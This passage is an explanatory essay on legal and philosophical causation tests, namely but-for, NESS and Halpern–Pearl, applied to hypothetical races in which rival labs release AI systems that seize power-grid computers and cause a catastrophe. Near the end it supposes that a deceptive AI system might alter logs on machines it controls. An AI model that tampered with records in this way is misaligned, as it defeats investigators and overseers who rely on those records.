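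The but-for requirement doesn't seem to have made drug convictions much harder. Weinstein (2019) argues that *Burrage* changed the reach of the 20-year penalty little or not at all, and reports that the number of people receiving prison sentences under the provision had nearly tripled since 2013. Prosecutors in those cases could call a toxicologist to testify about one person's body, but a prosecutor of lab A would need a witness on what another company would have decided to do.

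State courts also still rely on the test. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), the highest court in Massachusetts heard the case of Laura Doull, who died after a nurse practitioner failed to diagnose blood clots in her lungs. The jury found the nurse practitioner negligent but decided that the negligence had not caused the harm. A defence expert had testified that the disease was already months old, so an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing.

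Doull's family argued that the jury should have considered whether the negligence was a "substantial contributing factor". The judges rejected that argument and abandoned the standard for most negligence cases, but kept it for those involving asbestos and other toxic substances. They pointed out that a harm can have many but-for causes, so having several possible causes is no reason to drop the but-for test. The state's jury instruction on *Premises Liability* (2024) now cites the decision.

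A concurring opinion in *Doull v. Foster* accepted the outcome but not the reasoning. It warned that in cases with several causes, the but-for question leads jurors to speculate about what might have been and gives defendants the "empty chair" defence, in which they blame somebody who is not on trial. In Standby rival, A would be using an extreme version of that defence, since it would be blaming a company that hadn't released anything.

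### What ordinary people call a cause

Scalia relied on a claim about how people ordinarily speak, which researchers can test. In *Ordinary Causation*, Macleod (2019) surveyed a nationally representative sample of nearly 1,500 jury-eligible people. He had them apply the disputed language to short descriptions of cases to see when they found causation. The language came from a federal employment discrimination law, a hate crimes law, the drug law in *Burrage* and jury instructions in similar cases.

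The respondents' answers contradicted the Supreme Court's account of ordinary meaning. Some looser standards that the Court had rejected came closer to how respondents spoke and to their moral intuitions. Richard Wright, the legal scholar who developed the NESS test, cites the study's finding that 74% called a condition a cause even though it was not necessary for the outcome.

Some of that 74% may reflect disapproval. According to Kominsky's *Causal Superseding*, people typically judge someone who breaks a norm to be more of a cause of what follows. If the person in the description is a heroin dealer or a bigoted employer, a respondent may say "cause" partly to express blame. Jurors who learned that a lab had ignored its own safety policy might well do the same.

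Macleod's results seriously weaken the claim that but-for causation is simply what the words mean, but they matter less to the arguments from clarity and from what compliance would have achieved, which don't depend on how most people talk.

### Describing the harm more finely

One way to repair the test is to narrow the injury in step 1. Suppose the catastrophe in Late rival happened on a Tuesday and B's system would have caused one on the Friday. If the injury is "Tuesday's catastrophe", it depended on A's release. The same repair works in Standby rival if B could not have stepped in before Wednesday.

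We already think about killing this way. Everyone dies eventually, but a murderer still causes a death by bringing it forward. A's release would then be a cause even if it brought the deaths forward by only three days, though the compensation might be correspondingly small.

Naming the day doesn't help in Simultaneous or Surplus, where the other labs' releases would have caused the catastrophe on the same Tuesday. To restore dependence in those cases, we have to describe how the harm happened as well as when. In 1979 the philosopher Martin Bunzl used this approach to argue that overdetermination never really happens. When two rocks hit a window together, each affects exactly how the glass breaks, so that particular shattering, described in complete detail, needed both. Likewise, in Surplus, a power grid that has lost all its control computers differs from one that has lost two thirds of them,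 so A affected exactly how the grid failed.

Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, rejects so much detail because it counts things as causes that plainly aren't. A dog howling in the distance during a murder, an innocent bystander and a backup killer who never has to act presumably all make some tiny difference to exactly when and how the victim dies. By that standard, B would be a cause of the catastrophe in Standby rival merely because its preparations had used some electricity.

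Specifying the catastrophe only by its day avoids the problem of the howling dog but has odd results of its own. Suppose engineers at the power company held off A's system from Monday night until Tuesday morning. Without them the catastrophe would have come on Monday, so "Tuesday's catastrophe" depended on them, and they count among its causes. Adding a rule that only acts that bring the harm forward are causes would exclude the engineers, but not a technician whose routine upgrade sped up the network and brought the catastrophe forward from Wednesday.

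This matters less in court than in philosophy, because step 2 covers only allegedly negligent conduct. The technician did nothing wrong and would never be a defendant. It would be harder to exclude an office worker who carelessly left a password on a screen and so saved A's system a day. On this description of the injury, that worker's carelessness and A's release are both but-for causes of the whole catastrophe.

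### Testing the labs as a group

Another repair widens the conduct in step 2 to include every lab's. If all the labs had held back, the catastrophe would not have happened in any of the four cases. The American textbook *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts* proposed a rule of this kind, under which each defendant's conduct is a cause if their combined conduct is a but-for cause and testing them separately would clear them all.

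In *Burrage*, the government argued for what Scalia considered the same rule, applied to drugs instead of defendants. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected it, noting that, according to the textbook, no judicial opinion had approved it as of 1984.

A New York court reached a similar result in 1904 by treating the defendants as though they had acted together. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, which Robertson describes, 26 mill owners each discharged a small amount of pollution into a creek. Together they left it stinking and useless, but no single mill's discharge was necessary for that. The judge reasoned that each owner knew what the combined discharges would do, and inferred a common purpose that nobody had proved. Competing labs have no common plan either, but they watch each other closely, and in Surplus each might well know that the others were adding to the danger.

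Deciding who belongs in the group is hard. If we add a bakery to A and B in Simultaneous, it is still true that the catastrophe would not have happened had all three stayed closed that day. We can exclude the bakery by looking for the smallest group whose restraint would have prevented the harm. In Surplus, any two of the three labs form such a group, so every lab belongs to one. But the smallest group is A and B both in Late rival, where B's system did none of the damage, and in Standby rival, where B released nothing. The group test therefore can't distinguish a lab that contributed to the harm from one that only would have.

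Even in Simultaneous, where A and B clearly belong together, we still have to work out what each of them did. Schaffer uses the term "collectivism" for the view that overdetermining acts cause their effect only in combination. He argues against it with the example of two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment. Knowing about either throw, he argues, is enough to predict and explain the broken glass. He also doubts that a judge would be swayed by a vandal who said, "I didn't do it." If only the pair of throws is a cause, each vandal can truthfully deny having caused the damage, and each lab can do the same.

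The philosopher Hugh Mellor, on the collectivist side, argued that to predict or explain an effect, a cause must make it more likely. Once one rock is on course to break the window, the other adds nothing to the chance that it breaks. This is close to the lab's excuse put in terms of probability. Schaffer replies with a case of preemption, in which a vandal with a weak arm throws first and so stops a companion with a strong arm from throwing. The first vandal may have made the window less likely to break, but if it breaks, he still broke it.

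A lab that keeps a rival's riskier system off the market by deploying its own is in the same position as the weak vandal. If the lab's system then causes the catastrophe, it still did the damage, even though the rival's system was more likely to.

### The two-fires rule

Courts often keep the but-for test for ordinary cases but make an exception when two or more causes were each sufficient to produce the harm. The best-known example is *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), in which a fire that the railway had negligently started merged with another of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held the railway liable for the full damages because its fire was a material or substantial element in the loss.

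In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), the Wisconsin Supreme Court also held a railway liable after its fire merged with another. The judges suggested that the railway might have escaped liability if the other fire had been natural or far larger. Neither exception helps lab A, because B's release is a human act and B's system is no more dangerous than A's.

Section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, contains the modern version of the rule. If several acts occur and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm "at the same time" without the others, each counts as a factual cause. In *Doull v. Foster*, the Massachusetts judges adopted an instruction for such cases that begins with a story about two campers whose neglected fires merge and burn down a hunting lodge.

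The rule fits the Simultaneous case well. Either system alone would have caused the same catastrophe on the same day, so both releases are causes and neither lab can use the other's release as an excuse.

Late rival falls outside the Massachusetts instruction, which requires each cause to be "in operation" when the harm occurs, because B's system would have caused the harm days later. A very short gap may not matter. Robertson discusses a Florida case in which a policeman died of two bullet wounds, both fatal, received split seconds apart. His bulletproof vest should have stopped one of the bullets. The trial judge reasoned that the defective vest made no difference because the other bullet would have killed him anyway. The appeal court held that this reasoning was wrong, although the manufacturer won on another ground. Victims could use that decision if B's system had joined the attack while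 A's was still under way, but in Late rival it arrives after the damage is done.

Standby rival is even further from the rule, because section 27 applies only when several acts occur and B never acts. A could then insist on the ordinary but-for test, and its victims would have to argue that without A the catastrophe would have come later. That is odd, given the reason for the exception. According to the Institute's comment on section 27, a defendant whose act was fully capable of causing the harm should not escape liability because there was another sufficient cause. If the railway should not escape liability because of a second fire that actually burned, it is hard to see why A should escape because of a rival that never acted.

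The outcome in Surplus depends on which version of the rule a court follows. None of the three releases was sufficient alone, so they don't fit the main text of section 27. But a comment extends the section to an act that was necessary to some sufficient set of acts, on the same reasoning as the NESS test. In the Institute's illustration, three people lean on a car at once, each supplying half of the force needed to push it over a cliff. All three count as causes, and so would the three labs. The Massachusetts instruction, by contrast, requires each cause to be sufficient "without the other", and a footnote in *Doull v. Foster* treats these causal sets as an aid to thinking rather than a separate test. A, B and C could all escape liability under that instruction.

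Robertson thinks the Institute's extension goes too far. In his example, eight people carelessly lean on a car. Seven of them each supply 33% of the force needed to send it over the edge, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1%. Any three of the others supply 99%, so Harriet completes a sufficient set and counts as a cause, even though the seven together supply more than twice the necessary force. The Institute deals with Harriet by a separate rule that excuses trivial contributions. Robertson replies that no ordinary person would say she did any harm in the first place. As of 2009, he had found no court decision that used the causal-set approach.

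His objection doesn't help lab A in Surplus, since each system seized a third of the computers. But if the grid failed at 67%, three large labs' systems each seized 33%, and a start-up's system seized the last 1%, the start-up would be a factual cause of the collapse. Any two of the large labs' shares total 66%, so the start-up's 1% would complete a sufficient set with them. The start-up would then need the rule on trivial contributions to avoid liability.

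For cases like Surplus, Robertson prefers to treat the defendants as acting together. The fallback is William Prosser's idea for the car with no brakes, where he suggested holding each defendant liable for destroying the victim's claim against the other. The injury in step 1 then becomes the loss of that claim. If A had held back, the victims could have sued B in Simultaneous, Standby rival and Late rival, and both B and C in Surplus. A's release deprived them of those claims, so A passes the but-for test in all four cases.

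Few scholars and even fewer courts have supported Prosser's idea, and it fails when there are more rivals. If another lab had been waiting behind B in Standby rival, B could have made the same excuse as A, so the victims would have had no claim against B to lose.

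## Applying the NESS test

Prosser's idea and the other repairs keep the but-for question but change what it is applied to. The NESS test replaces that question with one about the conditions that actually held before the catastrophe.

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In *Causation* (2016), Richard Wright and the German legal scholar Ingeborg Puppe give much of the credit for the idea to John Stuart Mill. Mill argued in 1843 that a whole set of conditions brings an event about, even though we usually pick out one of them and call it the cause. A dropped match, for example, starts a fire only if there is also fuel and oxygen. But Mill apparently assumed that only one sufficient set would be present on any occasion. If so, removing any member of the set would prevent the event, so every member would also be a but-for cause. The assumption fails when two fires are heading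 for the same house and either would be enough to destroy it.

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré applied the idea to particular events in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. The philosopher John Mackie published a similar formula in 1965, the INUS condition (an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition). Wright and Puppe point out that Mackie used this formula only to describe general causal laws and kept the but-for test for particular events, although he often gets the credit for the NESS test.

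Wright developed the NESS test for injury cases in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) and defended it in a 1988 article. In *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (2011), he replied to his critics and explained at length what he meant by "sufficient". Wright (2023), in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton*, claims that academics generally accept the test and that the highest courts of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States increasingly use it. However, he is not neutral about his own test, and the Massachusetts judges in *Doull v. Foster* treated causal sets only as an aid to thinking.

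### The procedure

1. List the conditions that actually held before the harm.
2. Pick out a set of them that was sufficient for the harm.
3. Take the act out of that set.
4. See whether the conditions left in the set are still sufficient. If they aren't, the act was a cause.

An act needs to pass the test with only one set. In the Simultaneous case, we can choose the set that consists of A's release and the background (the users, networks and defences that a dangerous system would encounter). B's release is also on the list, but we don't have to include it in the set. If we then remove A's release, only the background is left, which harms nobody by itself. In the but-for test, we would remove A's release from the whole world, where B's release would still bring about the catastrophe.

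Step 4 is meant to exclude irrelevant conditions, such as a bakery's opening that morning, because the set would be just as sufficient without them. In *Causation and the Law* (2001), the philosopher Richard Fumerton and the legal scholar Ken Kress show how such a condition can still satisfy the step. Their example involves a blue shirt and a house fire, but the same argument applies to the bakery. Suppose the set includes the statement "either the bakery stayed closed, or A released its system into a vulnerable world". The statement is true because its second half is true, but it doesn't guarantee a catastrophe by itself. If we add that the bakery opened, it follows that A released its system, so the bakery's opening becomes a necessary element of a sufficient set. Fumerton and Kress propose excluding compound conditions that contain a part sufficient by itself.

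### Results in the four cases

| Case | Sufficient sets of actual conditions | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | A's release + background; B's release + background | A and B |
| Standby rival | A's release + background | A |
| Late rival | A's release + background; possibly B's release + background | A, and possibly B |
| Surplus | A's and B's releases + background; A's and C's + background; B's and C's + background | A, B and C |

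In Surplus, all three releases together with the background are also sufficient, but no single release is necessary for that set to be sufficient. A's release still passes the NESS test because it is necessary to two of the smaller sets, just as each of the three people leaning on the car was necessary to a pair that could push it over the cliff.

In Standby rival, B released nothing, so B's release can't belong to any set of actual conditions. A's release is a cause whether or not B would have stepped in. A judge applying the NESS test therefore doesn't need B's files to decide causation, and doubts about B's timing, its independence or the flaws in its system don't affect the result. Wright and Puppe allow a court to consider whether the victims would have been harmed anyway, but only after it has established causation, as a possible limit on legal responsibility.

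The sets in the table are much shorter than real ones. Fumerton and Kress describe a switchman whose failure to pull a switch lets two trains collide. His failure guaranteed the collision only because nobody else, including the reader's own brother and Bill Gates, was watching him. Each of their failures to watch is a necessary element of the sufficient set, just as the switchman's own failure is. By the same reasoning, everyone who might have stopped A's release but didn't is a cause of the catastrophe. Wright answers that the law needs to consider only wrongful conduct. This keeps the number of defendants manageable, but knowing that a lab is a NESS cause then tells us little about how much it contributed.

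### When the rival is too late

In Late rival, B released a system powerful enough to cause the catastrophe. If B's release and the background make a sufficient set, the NESS test counts B as a cause even though B's system did no damage. A would still count as a cause too, but that result would give us little reason to think A caused the catastrophe, since the test would give the same result for a lab whose system did no damage.

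B's launch plan appears to be a necessary element of a sufficient set, even though B released its system a few days after the harm. Step 1 lists only conditions that held before the harm, which excludes the release, but by then B had already finished its system and set a launch date. If nothing would have stopped the launch, those facts and the background guaranteed a catastrophe by the end of the week, and we are treating a catastrophe even some weeks later as the same harm.

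The Standby rival case has the same difficulty, because B's plan to release if A didn't also existed before the catastrophe. Given that plan, one of the two labs was bound to release.

Dates also don't help identify the cause when the unsuccessful act comes first. In one of Wright's examples, a woman drinks poisoned tea, but somebody shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning came before her death and would have killed her if she hadn't been shot.

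Wright answers that a set must be causally sufficient, which means that every condition in a causal law was met and the process the law describes ran to completion. Wright and Puppe give the example of a victim who drinks a poison with no antidote and is then beheaded. The conditions for death by bleeding were all met, but those for death by poisoning were not, because the victim has to be alive while the poison works. Similarly, if one fire destroys a house before another reaches it, there is no house left for the second fire to burn.

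In Late rival, the set of conditions that would make B's release a cause includes the target being undamaged when B's system struck. That condition never held, because A's system had already done the damage. In Standby rival, B's plan could do harm only through a release that never happened. On this account, A alone is a cause in both cases.

### Which kind of "sufficient"?

Fumerton and Kress distinguish five senses of "sufficient". Three concern logic, the meanings of words, and truths such as those of geometry, and none of these three senses explains how a catastrophe happens. The other two are lawful sufficiency and causal sufficiency.

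One fact is lawfully sufficient for another if the first, together with the laws of nature, logically guarantees the second. This relation has no direction in time. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't make the pole that tall. Causal sufficiency is supposed to exclude such cases.

Fumerton and Kress argue that lawful sufficiency gives the wrong result in one of Wright's own cases. A collapsed bridge blocks a river and prevents a ship from reaching port. A second bridge, further up the river, has also collapsed. Wright held that the second collapse was not a cause of the ship's delay, because the ship never got that far. But the second bridge had collapsed, the ship was below it and there was no other route. We can deduce from these facts that the ship won't arrive, without considering the first bridge. Under lawful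 sufficiency, then, the second collapse passes the NESS test, and so does B's release in Late rival.

Fumerton and Kress report that Wright told them he meant causal sufficiency. They object that he would then have to explain what makes a law causal without relying on the concept of causation, because otherwise the test is "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation."

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, makes a related objection about the poisoned tea. Wright would add to the set the condition that the woman was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that the set was already sufficient without it, since either the poison killed her or she was already dead. He also doubts that there is a natural place to stop adding conditions, because we might also have to add that she wasn't immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote in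 time. He concludes that the test sounds precise but lacks a definition of its most important word.

### Does Wright's answer assume what it should explain?

As a definition of causation, the NESS test presupposes the concept it is meant to define. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) quotes a passage in which Wright says that causal laws have a direction because meeting the conditions in the "if" part "causes" the outcome in the "then" part, and not the other way round. Somebody who didn't already understand causation could not learn what it is from this explanation.

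Mill's requirements for a law of nature, which Wright and Puppe describe, are a more serious attempt. The law must come from observation, hold without exception under any possible conditions, and belong to the simplest consistent set of laws that explains everything else. These requirements should rule out accidental regularities, but it is less clear how they rule out the second bridge, because "no ship gets past a completely blocked channel" also follows from well-established laws.

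The circularity matters less to someone judging a lab. To apply Wright's answer in Late rival, an investigator has to know how such systems do damage in general and what state the targets were in when B's system arrived. The investigator can learn both without first deciding whether B was a cause, just as a pathologist can know how a poison kills before finding out whether it killed a particular patient. The investigator might look for records of B's system seizing computers or of its attacks failing because the computers were already down.

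The test is much less useful if nobody knows which process was completed. Suppose the two systems struck within minutes of each other and the records were destroyed. An investigator would know that one or both releases were causes, but would need evidence to find out which, because Wright's definition only describes what to look for.

The but-for test needs causal knowledge too. Wright and Puppe point out that the only rational way to work out what would have happened without an event is to apply causal laws to an imagined situation. In Standby rival, we would also have to predict what B's managers would decide. Some people save the but-for test by describing the injury as destruction "by two fires". Wright and Puppe call this circular, because the description already assumes that both fires were causes. Their criticism is fair, but it is much like the one that Fumerton and Kress make of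 Wright.

### When the harm was a matter of chance

Fumerton and Kress also object that the NESS test presupposes determinism. They imagine a man who plants a bomb in a neighbour's house, set to explode when a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years decays. By bad luck, it explodes after five minutes. If radioactive decay is truly random, no set of conditions was sufficient for the explosion, so planting the bomb fails the NESS test. It passes the but-for test, because there would have been no explosion without it.

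They then add another neighbour, who has planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later if the first had not exploded. Planting the radioactive bomb now fails both tests, although that bomb plainly destroyed the house. This is the Standby rival case with an element of chance.

The four race cases avoid the problem by assuming that the releases were sufficient. A real lab could deny this. If its system had only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the lab might argue that its release was not a cause, because the release and the background conditions together did not guarantee a catastrophe.

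That argument confuses what people could predict with what was actually the case. The 5% might reflect ignorance about which instructions users would give the system or which networks it would reach. Once those things have happened, they are actual conditions and can go into the set. Many AI systems use random numbers to choose their outputs, but an algorithm usually generates them, and the numbers it produced are also facts. A lab would need to show that the outcome was undetermined even given all these facts. If it could, the NESS test would wrongly clear the lab.

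### Halpern's formal version

Halpern supplies the missing definition with a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on the others. He calls a set of events sufficient for a harm if the harm follows from them in every context, meaning every setting of the background circumstances that the model leaves open. The set is strongly sufficient if the harm still follows in every context no matter which other facts of the actual case we also hold fixed.

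Under his causal NESS test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that is strongly sufficient for the harm, and the set is no longer strongly sufficient without the act. (A further condition excludes unnecessary parts from the cause.)

In Standby rival, the model needs two equations:

- B releases if and only if A does not.
- The catastrophe happens if A or B releases.

In this model the catastrophe happens in every context, so even the empty set is sufficient for it. The excuse relies on this fact. But B did not actually release, and under Halpern's definition we can hold that fixed. There is then no catastrophe in a context where A holds back, so the empty set is not strongly sufficient. A's system causes the catastrophe whatever other actual facts we hold fixed, so the set containing only A's release is strongly sufficient, and A's release is a cause.

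The Late rival case needs an extra variable for whether B's system does any damage. B's release is sufficient for the catastrophe, because B's system will cause it if A's doesn't. But B's system did no damage. If we hold that fixed and consider a context in which A did not release, B releases and there is no catastrophe. B's release is therefore not strongly sufficient and doesn't count as a cause, whereas A's release does.

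This gives the results that Wright wanted and answers Halpern's point about the woman who dies either way. But the modeller has to know that B's system does damage only if A's has not already done it, and write that into an equation. Halpern accepts this and remarks that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model.

Halpern's version also has defects. He describes a candidate who wins an election that officials would have called off in bad weather. No set of votes guarantees a win in every context, because some contexts include bad weather, so nothing counts as a cause of the win. He therefore lets the modeller limit the contexts, which gives the modeller still more influence over the result.

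Beckers found another defect by reversing a case like Standby rival, so that A holds back and B therefore releases the system that causes the catastrophe. The catastrophe now depends on B's release, so B is a cause even under the but-for test. But B is not a cause under Halpern's version, because the catastrophe follows in every context even if we don't list B's release, and holding the actual facts fixed no longer stops it from following. We can avoid this result by adding contexts in which B was never ready to release, but the definition needs careful handling, because it can imply that the only lab whose system did any damage was not a cause.

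### Beckers's two definitions

Beckers, a philosopher who works on formal models of causation, defines NESS causes in terms of direct causes. A condition directly causes an outcome if, together with some other actual conditions, it guarantees the outcome through that outcome's own equation, and those other conditions would not do so alone. An act is a NESS cause of a harm if a chain of direct causes leads from the act to the harm.

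His main example has the same structure as Standby rival. A trainee assassin shoots and kills a victim. His supervisor, who is standing by, would have shot the victim if the trainee had lost his nerve. The trainee's shot is a direct cause of the death because it is enough to kill the victim regardless of what the supervisor does. By the same reasoning, A's release is a direct cause of the catastrophe.

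But if A holds back, its restraint directly causes B's release, which directly causes the catastrophe. Because causes form chains, A's restraint would then be a NESS cause of the catastrophe, so A would be a cause whichever option it chose.

In 2017, Beckers and Joost Vennekens proposed a definition that excludes acts of this kind. An act causes a harm only if it is a NESS cause of the harm and some alternative to it would not have been. If lab A's only alternative was to hold back, and holding back would have triggered lab B's release, A's release fails the second condition, so it is not a cause of the harm under this definition.

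A lab's release can still be a cause even if a rival could have replaced it. In Simultaneous and Surplus, the other labs release their systems regardless of what A does, so A's restraint would not have been part of any causal chain leading to the catastrophe, and A's release remains a cause. A's release is also a cause in Standby rival if A could have released a repaired system that kept B out of the market, because one harmless alternative is enough to meet the second condition.

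Beckers now thinks the definition mishandles preemption. Under his replacement, the Counterfactual NESS definition, the act must be a NESS cause along some route leading to the harm, and there must be an alternative that would not have been a NESS cause along that route or any part of it.

In Standby rival, A's release leads directly to the catastrophe, while A's restraint would have led to it through B's release. A's release is again a cause, because the second route isn't part of the first. In Late rival, A's release leads to the catastrophe through the damage A's system does. Without that release, the catastrophe would have come through damage done by B's system, and A's release is again a cause.

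| Case | Is A's release a cause under Halpern's version? | Under Beckers and Vennekens's definition? | Under the Counterfactual NESS definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standby rival | Yes | No | Yes |
| Late rival | Yes | No | Yes |
| Surplus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Counterfactual NESS definition also seems to treat restraint sensibly. Suppose again that A holds back and B's system causes the catastrophe. In the two-equation model, A's restraint leads to the catastrophe through B's release. A's release would have led to it directly, and Beckers counts a direct route as part of every other route, so A's restraint is not a cause.

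This result depends on how much detail the model contains. If we add a variable for A's system attacking its targets, a release by A would lead to the catastrophe only through that attack. The attack isn't part of the route through B, so A's restraint counts as a cause of what B did. Adding the variable doesn't change the verdict when A releases.

A lawyer for lab A might object that Beckers changed his definition only because he disliked its results. This is partly true, since he criticises other theorists for relying on intuitions about examples but changed his own definition because it handled examples of preemption badly. He and Vennekens had defended the earlier results by appealing to probabilities. But the earlier definition also implies that the trainee who shot the victim did not cause the death, and a lab that relies on it would have to accept that result too.

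## Applying the Halpern–Pearl definition

The equations in Halpern's and Beckers's versions of the NESS test come from structural causal models. Halpern and Pearl used the same kind of model to define causation. Their definition applies the but-for test while holding some of the other variables at chosen values.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, illustrate the method with a story by the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers hadn't. The model has five variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

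- ST: Suzy throws.
- BT: Billy throws.
- SH = ST. Suzy's rock hits the bottle if she throws.
- BH = BT and not SH. Billy's rock hits the intact bottle if he throws and hers hasn't hit it.
- BS = SH or BH. The bottle shatters if either rock hits it.

Whether the children throw depends on things outside the model, such as their moods. Halpern and Pearl call these factors exogenous and call a complete setting of them a context. The five variables inside the model are endogenous.

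Each equation works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. To find out what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown, we replace the equation for ST with ST = 0 and recalculate everything that depends on it. SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test.

Halpern and Pearl's equations contain general knowledge, such as the fact that rocks break bottles, and we use it to find the cause of one particular breakage. Halpern and Pearl give this distinction between general knowledge and particular causes as their answer to the objection that it may seem circular to look for causes with equations that already describe causal influence. An investigator who applies the NESS test relies on the same distinction.

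### The three conditions

In the symbols below, M is the model, u is the context, X = x is the suspected cause and φ is the harm. The sign ⊨ means that what follows is true in that model and context, ¬ means "not", and [X ← x′] means "after we set X to x′". X = x is a cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The act and the harm both happened.
- AC2: We can split the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find a value x′ for X and values w for W that satisfy both parts:
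  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. With W at the chosen values, changing the act prevents the harm.
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z₀] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z₀ stands for the actual values. If the act stays as it was, the harm still happens, even if we make only some of the changes to W and put any of the variables in Z back to their actual values.
- AC3: No smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, "dropping a match and sneezing" could be a cause of a forest fire.

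Roughly, Z is the route from the act to the harm, and W is everything off that route. We test whether the harm depends on the act with W fixed at some setting, called the contingency.

For Suzy, we can use the contingency that Billy doesn't throw. The bottle then shatters if she throws and stays whole if she doesn't, so her throw satisfies part (a). It also satisfies part (b), because her rock breaks the bottle whichever variables we return to their actual values.

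Billy's throw would also count as a cause under part (a) alone, since whether the bottle shatters depends on his throw if Suzy doesn't throw. But his rock never hit the bottle, so BH was 0. If we set BH back to 0 while Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, the bottle stays whole, so his throw fails part (b) and is not a cause.

This wording of AC2 dates from 2005. In the original 2001 version, part (b) applied only to the whole contingency at once, which let too many things count as causes. Suppose one man loads a gun that nobody fires, while another man shoots a prisoner dead with a different gun. Under the original definition, loading the unfired gun was a cause of the death. By the same reasoning, a company that sold chips to a rival lab could have been a cause of the catastrophe even if the rival never released anything.

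In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) simplified AC2 by letting us hold variables in W only at their actual values. Part (b) then holds automatically, so it drops out. We can no longer suppose that Billy didn't throw, because he did, but we can hold BH at its actual value, 0, and ask what would have happened without Suzy's throw. The bottle would have stayed whole, so her throw is still a cause. According to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of his book *Actual Causality*, Halpern presents this version as his best.

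### The Standby rival case

Four variables are enough for Standby rival. A is 1 if lab A deploys, R is 1 if the rival is ready, B is 1 if the rival deploys and C is 1 if the catastrophe happens. A and R are both 1 in the actual context, and the equations are:

- B = R and not A
- C = A or B

| Setting | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| What happened: A = 1, R = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A = 0, R = 1, with the rival free to respond | 1 | 1 |
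| A = 0, R = 1, with B held at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 1, R = 1, with B held at 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the rival is free to respond, the catastrophe happens even without A's release, which is the lab's excuse. If we hold B at its actual value of 0, the catastrophe depends on A's release, which therefore satisfies part (a). It also satisfies part (b), because it is enough for the catastrophe whichever other variables we restore to their actual values. A's release is therefore a cause, and the 2015 version gives the same result.

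Holding B at 0 means imagining that a ready rival stayed out even though A held back. Halpern and Pearl use a similar contingency for two fires heading towards a house. They imagine firefighters arriving after the first fire would have reached the house but before the second does. For the labs, we might imagine a regulator blocking B's launch at the last minute. The contingency doesn't have to be likely, because we use it to separate what A's system did from what B's would have done.

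The rival's readiness is not a cause. To make C depend on R, we have to set A to 0, since otherwise A's system brings on the catastrophe whatever R is. With A at 0, there is a catastrophe if R is 1 and none if R is 0, so readiness satisfies part (a). For part (b), we keep R at 1 and A at 0 and put B back to its actual value of 0. Then nobody releases a system and there is no catastrophe, so readiness fails part (b). Moving B into the contingency doesn't change this result, because we would have to set B to 0 to satisfy part (a), and part (b) would fail for the same reason.

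A's release would also be a cause if the rival hadn't been ready, because it would then pass the ordinary but-for test. A judge can therefore decide whether A's release was a cause without seeing the rival's files, as under the NESS test.

Now suppose the modeller leaves out B and writes a single equation, C = A or R. This gives the same value of C as the two equations did for every combination of A and R, but the model no longer includes the fact that the rival never deployed. A and R have identical roles. If we set A to 0, C depends on R, and there is no B to restore to its actual value of 0. The rival's readiness therefore counts as a cause of the catastrophe, even though the rival's system played no part in it.

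Under the 2015 version, leaving out B also changes A's status. We can't set R to 0, because the rival was in fact ready, so changing A alone no longer prevents the catastrophe. A's release and the rival's readiness become a joint cause, and each is only part of it.

### The Late rival case

In Late rival, B does release, so we need variables for whose system did the damage. Let HA be 1 if A's system damages its targets and HB be 1 if B's system does:

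- HA = A
- HB = B and not HA
- C = HA or HB

These are the equations for the bottle, with labs instead of children. A's release is a cause and B's is not, because HB was actually 0. If we left out HA and HB and wrote C = A or B, both releases would have the same status, as in Simultaneous.

Halpern and Pearl conclude from the bottle example that, to argue that one act rather than another was the cause in a case of preemption, we need a variable whose value depends on which act was the cause. The variable may record a time, but it doesn't have to. They compare it with evidence in a murder trial. If two people shot at the victim from different sides, the prosecutor can point to the side where the bullet entered.

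For the labs, the equivalent of the bullet wound would be traces of whose system's copies acted. Besides records of failed attacks on computers that were already down, investigators could look for:

- logs that show which processes took control of each computer, and when
- model files left on the seized machines, which they could compare with each lab's own copies
- the accounts and network addresses that sent the commands.

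A system capable of deception might have altered the logs on machines it controlled, so records kept by network operators elsewhere would be more reliable. In Standby rival, the relevant variable is whether B deployed at all, which is much easier to establish.

One might object that the equation for HB builds the answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl anticipate this and offer another model with a variable for each time. Suppose A's system strikes on Tuesday and B's would strike on Friday:

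- H1 = A. An attack succeeds on Tuesday if A has released.
- C1 = H1. The grid is down on Tuesday if that attack succeeds.
- H2 = B and not C1. An attack succeeds on Friday if B has released and the grid is still up.
- C2 = C1 or H2. The grid is down on Friday if it was already down or if Friday's attack succeeds.

On both days, an attack can succeed only if the grid is still up, and once the grid is down it stays down. A's release is a cause of C2 and B's is not, even though the grid would have been down on Friday without A. So nobody has to narrow the injury to "Tuesday's catastrophe" to make A a cause.

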